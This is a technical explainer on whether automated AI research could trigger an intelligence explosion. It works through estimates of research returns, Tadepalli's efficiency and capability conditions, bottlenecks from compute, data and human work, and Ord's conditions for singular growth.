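Efficiency rises about a thousandfold in both cases, in less than four years in one and more than eight in the other. The second doublings differ by only about a month, so the two cases would be hard to tell apart at first.

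When *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before. Even an infinite number of such doublings would take only about 90 months, so the equation implies singular growth. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. Presumably, some limit missing from the equation would take effect first.

The value of *r* determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but the size of the change also depends on λ. If λ were 1, meaning the AI workforce duplicated none of its work, and *r* were still 1.2, the growth rate would roughly triple over ten doublings, because each increase in the workforce would then add more to progress.

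Progress can also be fast when *r* is below 1. Forethought gives an example in which *r* is 0.7 and AI systems have just taken over all AI research, which makes their capacity double in the first month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows from the start, but capacity rises about thirtyfold in under a year. Eth and Davidson think the best AI systems may have been improving by a similar amount each year when they wrote. So a developer could see a burst of rapid progress after automating its research even if no intelligence explosion followed.

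### Estimating returns from human research

Nobody can yet observe fully automated AI research, so researchers estimate *r* from fields in which people did the work. If both efficiency and research effort have grown steadily, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

The best data come from computer chess. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024) studied Stockfish, a leading chess program that anyone can help to improve. Its developers record the tests they run on proposed changes and the Elo points each successful change adds. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests, and converted the Elo gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. Their central estimate of *r* was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, according to *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary by Epoch AI, the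 research organisation where they worked. The estimate is just below the threshold, but the true value could plausibly be above it.

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement and a count of the people publishing relevant work. Forethought lists the central estimates as 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by reward), 1.1 for linear programming (a type of optimisation problem) and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles. All four are above 1, but none by a statistically significant margin, and Epoch AI gives more weight to chess because the chess data are better.

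These figures are high compared with the rest of the economy. Epoch AI cites an estimate of about 0.32 for the whole United States economy, and got about 0.25 when it tried to reproduce that figure. Computer chips are at the other extreme. Thorstad's figures for Moore's law correspond to an *r* of about 5, and Forethought reports a similar figure for AI chips between 2006 and 2022. Predictions about automated research will therefore differ greatly depending on whether they are based on the whole economy or on chips.

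Language models are the most relevant case, but estimates of *r* for them depend heavily on how research effort is measured. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, tried two measures. The first, the number of published papers on language processing, gave a central estimate of 1.89. The second combined OpenAI's staff, which had grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022, with its spending on computing power, which had grown about 3.7-fold a year. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight because it accounted for roughly that share of research spending. Efficiency had grown about threefold a year, slightly less than the combined inputs, which gives an *r* of about 0.96.

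| Source | Field | Measure of research effort | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Published papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Published papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | None given |

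Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, also writing for Forethought in 2025, use a central value of 1.2 for *r*, based on computer vision, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Eth and Davidson's best guess is higher, about 1 to 4. They start with estimates like those above and raise them for two reasons. Developers can combine better training with other improvements, such as better prompts and tools, and some improvements let AI systems do new things instead of the same things more cheaply. They think each of these might raise *r* by up to a factor of two. The top of their range also matches a rough calculation for algorithms in general, which had typically become 28% more efficient each year while the number of programmers grew by about 7%. They warn readers to be especially cautious about that calculation.

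### How far to trust the estimates

Most of the estimates measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The model is about how much research AI systems can do once they are running, so *A* should measure how much compute they need to run. The figures for computer vision and language models measure the compute needed to train a system to a given standard, while those for reinforcement learning measure how much experience a system needs. These kinds of efficiency might improve at similar rates, but the model doesn't imply that they will.

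Ho and Whitfill also point out that measures of effort in one field leave out the work in other fields that it often depends on. For example, the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, uses a type of shortcut connection that came largely from computer vision. Company figures also leave out the academic research that companies use. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic effort has grown more slowly than the companies' own, so including it would raise *r*.

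An upward bias in the estimates may be more serious. Computers were also getting better while every one of these fields improved, so the estimates may give researchers too much credit. Eth and Davidson lower their best guess to about 0.5 to 2 for a world with a fixed stock of chips. One simple adjustment for scarce compute in Ho and Whitfill's paper would cut every estimate to about a third, putting them all below 1.

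Jones's equation may also fail for full automation, which could multiply research effort many times over in a short period. Jones had in mind economies in which research effort grows by a few per cent a year. The equation doesn't limit how much work researchers can do at once, so it implies that a large enough workforce could make unlimited progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill find this implausible, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time to finish. They think analysts have learned most of what they can from existing data, and propose experiments instead, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover.

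So the evidence puts *r* somewhere near 1 without showing which side of it.

### Better researchers and more researchers

The simple model also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objects to this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). He points out that, under this model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible.

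Tadepalli's own model divides AI research into many tasks. AI can do a share α (alpha) of them, which he calls "capability", and only people can do the rest. "Efficiency" is the amount of work AI can do on its share of the tasks with a given amount of computing power. The model holds the numbers of chips and human researchers fixed.

The tasks complement one another, so doing one of them very well only partly makes up for neglecting another. The number σ (sigma), which lies between 0 and 1, describes how far it can. If σ is 0, extra work on one task does nothing to make up for a shortage on another. If *L* is the human labour available and *X* the AI labour, both counted in researchers, the most research they can do together is:

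R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 0.5, this simplifies to R = 1/(α²/X + (1−α)²/L). The formula applies when there is enough AI labour for the tasks AI can do. If there is too little, people help with those tasks too, and R is L + X.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 human researchers and σ is 0.5. The table shows how much research it can do with different AI systems.

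| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour, in researchers | Total research, in researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | about 1,100 |
| 90% | 100,000 | about 9,250 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 99% | 100,000 | about 92,600 |

Making the AI a hundred times as efficient while it can still do only 90% of the tasks raises total research from about 1,100 to 9,250. Further efficiency gains alone could not raise it above 10,000, because the 100 people cannot keep up with the remaining tasks. Increasing the AI's share of tasks from 90% to 99% adds almost nothing if AI labour stays at 1,000, since the same labour has to cover more tasks. The two improvements together multiply total research by more than 80.

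### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli replaces labour with *R* in Jones's equation to find out when this research would accelerate itself. Here *A* stands for the general level of AI technology, and efficiency and capability both depend on it. When *A* rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% (eta) and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ% (mu).

AI labour then grows in proportion to A^η. The ceiling that the human-only tasks impose grows in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)). In the long run, total research grows at the slower of these two rates. For the growth rate of *A* to keep rising, the slower rate still has to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, which gives two conditions:

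- Efficiency returns, λη/β, must be above 1.
- Capability returns, λμ/((1−σ)β), must be above 1.

Efficiency returns are the same as *r* in the simple model, provided that *r* measures the cost of running AI systems. The simple model has no equivalent of the capability condition. Rapid improvement in efficiency cannot make up for slow improvement in capability, or the reverse. If the capability condition fails, AI becomes ever cheaper to run on the tasks it can do, but the tasks that people must still do limit overall progress. If the efficiency condition fails, AI can do more and more of the tasks, but there is not enough AI labour to do them.

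In this model, some tasks always remain that only people can do, but an explosion can still happen if their share shrinks quickly enough. This condition is easier to check in advance than one that begins with full automation, because researchers can measure how fast AI is taking over tasks while people still do some of them.

### Putting numbers on the conditions

Tadepalli estimates both returns from recent trends. He divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff, which has been about 0.86 a year on a logarithmic scale, or 2.4-fold. For efficiency he combines four estimates:

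- The price of running freely downloadable models that reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science, after allowing for cheaper hardware, implies growth of 1.17 a year on the same scale.
- The computing power needed to train language models to a given standard implies 0.99.
- The computing power needed to train image classifiers implies 0.92.
- A study that retrained older designs with and without particular innovations implies only 0.09, if one counts just the gains that do not depend on the size of the model.

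He gives the first estimate half the weight because it is the only one about running costs, and divides the rest equally among the other three. The result is 0.92 a year, or about 2.5-fold. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives efficiency returns of 1.07. His 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52.

The central figure depends on these weights. With equal weights on all four estimates, efficiency would grow by about 0.79 a year and the returns would be about 0.92, which is below the threshold. The price-based estimate alone would give about 1.36. Tadepalli has a good reason to prefer the price-based estimate, but that estimate comes from a small number of models over about a year and a half.

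Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses time horizons instead. He assumes that an AI system can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer, so the share of work left to people is the share made up of longer tasks. He estimates this share from the times skilled people took on 96 software and research tasks, as measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. On the curve he fits to this data, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that was left to people.

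METR found that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software and excludes the rest because it came from training with more computing power. On that estimate, software progress alone would reduce the human-only share by a little over two-thirds each year. With σ at 0.61, capability returns are 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

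This figure is well above 1, but it relies on little data about long tasks. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5. If Tadepalli fitted the curve to all tasks longer than one hour, the returns would fall to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clearer goals than real research and are scored automatically, so AI may take over the messier work more slowly than its time horizon suggests.

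Nobody has measured σ directly either. Tadepalli takes his central value from a model of economic growth. He allows σ to be as low as 0, partly because *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports very different results for different measures of research compute. The capability condition is not very sensitive to σ. With σ at 0 and the other inputs at their central values, capability returns would still be about 1.35.

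### What the 49% means

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, each with inputs drawn at random from the ranges he considered plausible. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition held in 7%, and neither held in the remaining 7%.

The 49% is the share of simulations that produced a software intelligence explosion, and he warns against reading it as the probability of one. The share depends on the ranges he chose. It is close to half mainly because his central estimate of efficiency returns is close to 1. Capability returns had a median of 2.01 in the simulations, well below the central value of 3.45, because the ranges for σ and for the distribution of task lengths lie mostly below their central values.

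More informatively, efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. The growth rate of efficiency also affects the outcome more than any other input to the model. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli calculates that learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. AI companies could therefore settle much of the question by measuring how quickly their systems are getting cheaper to run for the same quality of work.

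Some of the model's limits make an explosion look easier than it would be. For example, the model treats computing power only as a way to run AI researchers, so experiments never compete with them for chips. The figures for staff and running costs come from different periods, which could bias the efficiency returns either way.

In another respect, the model may be too pessimistic. If an AI system became better than any person at choosing which research to pursue, Tadepalli would count this only as doing the same task more efficiently. His results would therefore leave out any explosion that depended on superhuman judgement, even though such judgement is what people have in mind when they imagine a superintelligence designing its successor.

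Tadepalli does not intend his model for fully automated research. If it is applied to a superintelligence that could do every cognitive task in AI research, only the efficiency condition remains, because no human-only tasks would hold the system back. On Tadepalli's figures, that was the harder of the two conditions to meet. It depends on how quickly ideas for making AI cheaper run out, and a system can exceed humans at every task without making those ideas more plentiful.

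## Could shortages of compute, data or human work stop the acceleration?

Shortages could stop the acceleration, because research needs several inputs and plenty of one may not make up for a lack of another. Suppose thinking and programming take 90% of the time in a research project, and experiments take the other 10%. If AI makes the thinking and programming 100 times faster and the experiments take as long as before, the project takes 0.9% + 10% = 10.9% of its original time, so it is about 9 times faster. Even if thinking and programming took no time, the project would be only 10 times faster. Running fewer experiments would then help more than speeding up the thinking further. If the project could also halve its experiments, it would take 5.9% of its original time and be about 17 times faster.

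Whether a laboratory can do this depends on whether thinking and experiments are complements or substitutes. Cars and drivers are complements, because a taxi company with ten cars gains little from a thousand drivers. Gas and electricity are substitutes, because either can heat a house. In AI research, thinking and experiments could be either. They are complements if researchers have to test every idea at great expense, and substitutes if researchers can choose their tests so well that they need far fewer.

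Whitfill and Wu describe the possibilities with a standard formula from economics:

F = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

*F* is total research effort, *K* is the compute available for experiments, *L* is research labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight of compute. As in Tadepalli's model, σ describes how well one input can replace another, but here the inputs are labour and compute instead of research tasks. Labour and compute are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. The table shows what happens when compute stays fixed and both inputs have equal weight.

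| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as much | 2 times as much |
| 0.83 | 6 times as much | 32 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times as much | No limit |
| 2 | 30 times as much | No limit |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses a case like the one in the second row, in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would make software progress only about 30 times faster. This bottleneck would eventually stop the acceleration, but by then developers would be making a year's worth of progress every couple of weeks.

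### Chips for experiments

Experiments use a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. If each new idea needs a large experiment, a million AI researchers with the same chips could propose many more ideas but could not test them.

Whitfill and Wu work out how σ affects a software intelligence explosion once AI can replace human researchers:

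- If σ is above 1, the condition is the familiar one that the returns to research, *r*, are above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's weight, 1−γ, has to be above 1. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, *r* has to be above 3.
- If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of compute limits research effort, so progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as technology improves. In that case human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

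Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of four companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, a company that wants to keep its costs down should use much more compute per employee. If they are complements, the ratio should change much less. They compared this ratio with relative prices in 27 observations between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year.

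Whitfill and Wu's main estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. But this version of the model does not account for the growing size of frontier models. Researchers might learn little from an experiment that was large enough to be informative in 2016 if they now train models with many thousands of times as much compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best model. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages, because models grew faster than chip prices fell. This version gave an estimate of −0.10 for σ. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

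| Data and method | σ using raw compute | σ using frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimates | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu consider all the raw-compute estimates qualitatively similar, but one of them, 0.89, is on the other side of the threshold, so even the raw-compute version does not consistently point to an explosion.

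The data are also weak. Headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Most importantly, Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. Based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, they assumed that every company used one-third as much compute for research as for training in every year. This is very different from the estimate that 90% of OpenAI's compute went on experiments. The error would not matter if the true ratio was constant, but could distort both results if it changed. The assumption is especially damaging to the frontier-experiments version, because it implies that no company ever changed the number of such experiments it ran.

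No later study has settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and would like companies to run randomised experiments of the kind Ho and Whitfill proposed. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If labour and compute are strong complements, doubling only one should help very little.

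### Can better researchers make do with fewer experiments?

How much a shortage of compute would slow the acceleration depends largely on whether researchers can learn what works in a large model by testing small ones. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale tend to need the most compute to find and test. But developers already predict some properties of large models from very small ones. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) suggest in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that further research could improve these predictions, but they describe the evidence on compute as mixed.

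Whitfill and Wu's model treats the benefit of small experiments as fixed. If researchers can learn as much from a run one-thousandth the size of the frontier model, they can run 1,000 times as many experiments. A fixed benefit does not change the conditions for an explosion. But if AI systems kept getting better at learning from small experiments, the same chips would support a growing number of useful experiments.

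Some evidence now suggests that AI systems are getting better at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight AI research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system wrote the code, so programming skill had little effect on the outcome. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a common data-centre chip. At least two human experts also attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt served as the standard.

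The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as that standard, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If efficiency in frontier research grew at the same rate, the effect would be a bit like doubling the chips available for experiments every three months, while the world's stock of AI chips doubles about every seven months.

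This may not be true of frontier research, however. The problems fit on one chip and had clear, quick scoring, so they do not test whether a small result carries over to a huge model. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule for four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested roughly halved, although four problems are too few to be sure. The models also improved much more slowly when measured by the quality of their final results instead of the compute they needed, with a doubling every 14.6 months. Being twice as efficient in these tests means getting a result in half the time on the same chip, which is not the same as needing half as many chips.

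Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more thinking could replace some compute. They made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran. It became about 1.38 times as efficient with experimental compute, though the 95% interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no improvement, and its total costs rose by 53%. The model also started writing down numerical predictions before experiments and setting rules for stopping experiments early. Accurate predictions would save compute by making some experiments unnecessary. In a separate test on 1,173 past experiments, models had closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a simple guess (that the next score would equal the last) and the best accuracy that random variation allows.

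### Chips for running AI researchers

AIs that do research need chips to run on as well as chips for their experiments. At first, there might be plenty of chips to run them. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one set of AI research tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on work lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. Leading companies employ only thousands of human researchers.

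The calculation assumes that an expert-level AI system would need about as much compute to run as current systems do. It also counts chips that presumably serve customers. But even if expert work needed 1,000 times as many tokens, the central estimate would still be 20,000 researchers. A shortage of chips for running AI researchers is therefore unlikely to prevent a large initial increase in research labour.

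The shortage would matter more later, because a company can at first run more AI researchers by moving chips from other uses. Once it has moved all the chips it can spare, it can increase the number of AI researchers only by making them more efficient, which was usually the harder condition to meet in Tadepalli's simulations. OpenAI announced in July 2026, as quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That share cannot exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less, and it cannot keep growing at that rate for long.

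### Training compute

A developer could have excellent algorithms and still lack the compute to train a model that benefits from them. Some algorithms help only at large scale. The Transformer, for instance, greatly improves models trained with a lot of compute but makes less difference to small ones. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimate that better algorithms made the first phase of training about 2.5 times as efficient each year at frontier scale but only 1.5 times as efficient at small scale.

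Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Suppose *T* is 100. Raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 has no effect. Doubling *T* to 200 would then raise capability to 40,000. In this case, automated researchers could invent better algorithms that would bring no benefit until more chips arrived.

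But developers may have found algorithms of this kind because they expected to have more chips every year. They had little reason to look for methods that get the most out of a fixed number of chips. Automated researchers with scarce compute would have good reason to look for them, although nobody knows how many such methods exist.

Developers can also improve an existing model through more post-training or better tools, without training a new one from scratch. More efficient training methods would let them reach the same ability with a smaller run. These approaches might also shorten the minimum time per generation, since a full training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far these approaches can go.

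### Data

Bigger training runs need more data, and developers have already used much of the text on the internet. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Developers have traditionally also used demonstrations by people who do a task well, but these people may have little to teach a system that is already better than they are.

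AI systems can produce some of their own data by practising on problems with checkable answers, which has worked well in mathematics and programming. The same approach partly suits AI research because a system can change a training program, run it and measure the result, although these tests use compute. In biology, by contrast, testing an idea may take months in a laboratory.

A shortage of data might therefore limit what the successors are good at without stopping the loop. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help AI systems find better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. Algorithmic progress can accelerate even if only the narrow capabilities improve. The result could be a series of systems that keep getting better at AI research but improve much less at medicine or management, and these would not be superintelligences.

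Researchers also disagree about how much past progress came from better data. Cunningham and colleagues quote Beren Millidge's claim that "most algorithmic progress is data progress", which, if true, would make data a more serious constraint. Some of those gains, such as filtering poor text out of a collection, can be made only once. But developers can keep adding new practice problems and simulated workplaces for models to learn in, and AI systems could help build them.

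### Work that still needs people

People may limit the speed of AI research until AI can do all of it. In the opening example, suppose the 10% that stays the same is work only people can do. If AI instead did 99% of the work 100 times faster, the whole project would be about 50 times faster instead of 9 times. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and colleagues in which sufficiently rapid automation of both software and hardware research can produce an explosion despite such bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues add that there is no good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

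Deciding which problems are worth solving may be one of those tasks. *TasteVal* does not measure this, because it gave every model its problem. Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. The best human researchers measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

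AI systems' ability to invent new methods could be another limit. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted, and it found none with a component that was completely new to the research literature. Most were standard methods with adjusted settings or new combinations of published ideas. None of the human experts' solutions had a completely new component either, so forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

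A superintelligence could do almost all of this work, but people could still slow research down by requiring human approval for important experiments or inspecting each successor before using it.

### Temporary spurts

AI research could accelerate for a while and then slow down if AI can improve only part of an AI system. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that needs two algorithms, with efficiencies *A*₁ and *A*₂, where AI can improve only the second. The two algorithms' compute requirements add up, so overall efficiency *A* is given by 1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂.

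Suppose the system needs 100 units of compute, 10 for the first algorithm and 90 for the second. The table shows what happens as AI repeatedly halves the compute the second algorithm needs.

| Times AI has halved the cost | First algorithm | Second algorithm | Total | Gain in overall efficiency from the latest halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 100 | |
| 1 | 10 | 45 | 55 | 82% |
| 2 | 10 | 22.5 | 32.5 | 69% |
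| 3 | 10 | 11.3 | 21.3 | 53% |
| 4 | 10 | 5.6 | 15.6 | 36% |
| 5 | 10 | 2.8 | 12.8 | 22% |
| 6 | 10 | 1.4 | 11.4 | 12% |

The early gains are large, and the loop would accelerate if they increased the supply of AI researchers enough for each halving to arrive sooner than the last. But overall efficiency can never rise more than tenfold, because the first algorithm always uses 10 units. At the start, a 1% improvement in the second algorithm raises overall efficiency by about 0.9%. After six halvings, the same improvement raises overall efficiency by only about 0.12%. The loop therefore weakens even if AI finds improvements to the second algorithm as easily as before.

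A spurt can also end because an algorithm is close to its limit. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's theoretical speed, no improvement to that program can make it more than twice as fast.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where testing an improvement takes few resources, such as in making a finished model run faster. It may help less with the basic design of the network, which takes many resources to test. Early measurements of a spurt in progress could therefore look like the start of an explosion when AI is only using up the easiest gains. A tenfold gain might be enough to let AI improve the basic design too, which would keep the spurt going.

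### Using revenue to buy more chips

So far we have assumed a fixed stock of chips, as the definition of a software intelligence explosion requires. In practice, better AI systems earn more money, which their developers can spend on chips for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training. Those chips help produce still better systems. Cunningham and colleagues say this loop is clearly already operating within AI companies, whose revenue has typically grown about threefold a year. Much of the money still comes from investors who expect future profits, so companies can buy chips before their systems have earned enough to pay for them.

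The extra chips can make up for a software loop that is too weak to accelerate by itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the strengths of three channels add together:

- better algorithms that lead to more capable AI researchers
- revenue that pays for more training compute and data
- revenue that pays for more experiments and more AI researchers

Progress accelerates if the channels' strengths add up to more than 1. For example, strengths of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2 would total 1.1, although none would be enough alone. If the training and data channel were strong enough, it could produce acceleration without any improvement in algorithms.

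This loop is much slower than the software loop because, as Chan and colleagues note, hardware improvements usually depend on years of manufacturing and construction. One company can get chips sooner by outbidding another, but that does not increase the total number of chips. It can also divert chips from serving its customers, but then it loses revenue that was supposed to pay for more chips.

Data centres need land, electricity and permission from local authorities as well as money. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. They also mention that the economy might not grow fast enough to keep financing ever larger investments. The stock of AI chips is already more than tripling each year, and today's rate of AI progress partly depends on that growth. For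 this loop to accelerate progress, companies would have to add chips even faster or get more out of each one. AI systems already help engineers design chips, and Chan and colleagues suggest that they might eventually speed up robotics enough to automate chip production.

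## How fast could an intelligence explosion go, and where would it stop?

The speed of an intelligence explosion depends mainly on how long each AI system takes to produce a better one, and the explosion would stop at the first limit the systems could not overcome. Some people expect AI to reach superintelligence "in a year, months, or even days", as Naam puts it in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, where he argues against that view. Ord works out which kinds of growth a feedback loop can produce and what each requires, but does not predict a date.

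### Three kinds of growth

Let *A* be the ability or efficiency of the best AI systems, and dA/dt the speed at which it rises. These equations are examples of three kinds of growth:

- Exponential growth: dA/dt = A
- Growth that is faster than exponential but not singular: dA/dt = A(1 + log A)
- Singular growth: dA/dt = A²

With dA/dt = A, the percentage growth rate never changes. With A(1 + log A), it rises by the same amount each time *A* doubles. With A², it doubles each time *A* doubles. All three start at 1 in the table, and the unit of time could be a year or a decade.

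| Time | dA/dt = A | dA/dt = A(1 + log A) | dA/dt = A² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 5.6 | No finite value |
| 2 | 7.4 | 595 | |
| 3 | 20 | 194 million | |

If *A* grows at a rate of A², the first doubling takes half a unit of time, the next a quarter and the next an eighth, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit. If the rate is A(1 + log A), the first three doublings take 0.53, 0.34 and 0.26 units. Later doublings keep getting shorter, but so slowly that their total time has no limit. *A* therefore grows without limit but is still finite at any given time.

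In models such as Jones's, where the speed of progress is proportional to a power of *A*, growth faster than exponential always reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that this follows from the formula and does not hold for feedback loops in general.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil thought that A(1 + log A) growth was the most realistic. He argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that the rate of progress itself grows exponentially. An appendix to his later book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), uses the same equation for the world's knowledge of how to build computers. The logarithm represents a network effect, in which each member benefits in proportion to the logarithm of the network's size. Kurzweil also found it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a world with finite matter and energy. Ord thinks the equation could describe AI researchers who learn a little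 from one another, but that duplicated work, or ideas that get harder to find, could easily upset the balance it needs.

The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised by how little it takes to produce singular growth. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) supposed that computers add to the world's knowledge in proportion to their total power. If that power is proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential. If more knowledge makes each computer faster and increases their number, total power is proportional to the square of knowledge and growth is singular. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) later showed that any exponent above 1 is enough. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, similarly concluded that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth.

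But singular growth can take a long time to become dramatic. If dA/dt = A^1.01, *A* becomes infinite only at time 100. At time 3 it is just 21, slightly above the exponential figure of 20 and far below 194 million. We therefore can't infer much about how fast growth will be in the near future from whether it is singular.

### Improvement in steps

These equations assume that every improvement immediately helps produce the next one, but real feedback takes time. Ord gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from the loudspeaker it feeds. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps at intervals of about a tenth of a second. In AI research, a better training method may speed up further research only after developers have used it to train a model, which can take months.

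A fixed delay between improvements rules out singular growth. Suppose a system's ability, A, rises by A² once a year instead of continuously at a rate of A² a year. Starting from 1, it reaches 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, 3,263,442. This is much faster than exponential growth, but ability remains finite at every date because the system has completed only a finite number of steps, each of which adds a finite amount. The same is true if the steps get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

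Singular growth therefore requires infinitely many trips round the feedback loop in a finite time. Ord calls the time one trip takes the generation time. If *Tₙ* is the *n*th generation time and Δ*Aₙ* is the amount that generation adds to *A*, his theorem is:

*A* grows singularly if and only if Σ*Tₙ* is finite and Σ∆*Aₙ* is infinite.

The generation times must shrink fast enough that their total is finite. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps. The gains must also add up to more than any finite amount, which Ord calls the boundlessness condition.

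If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many generations finish before any given date, so *A* is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, *A* can never rise by more than that total. If the times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many generations finish by a certain date, and *A* passes every finite level before then.

The gains can shrink from one generation to the next. Gains of 50, 25, 16.7 and so on, as in one of the series that tested Chalmers's argument, would satisfy the theorem, but gains of 50, 25, 12.5 and so on would not. The generation times have to shrink quite quickly. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on have no finite total, while times of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 of a year and so on add up to about 1.64 years.

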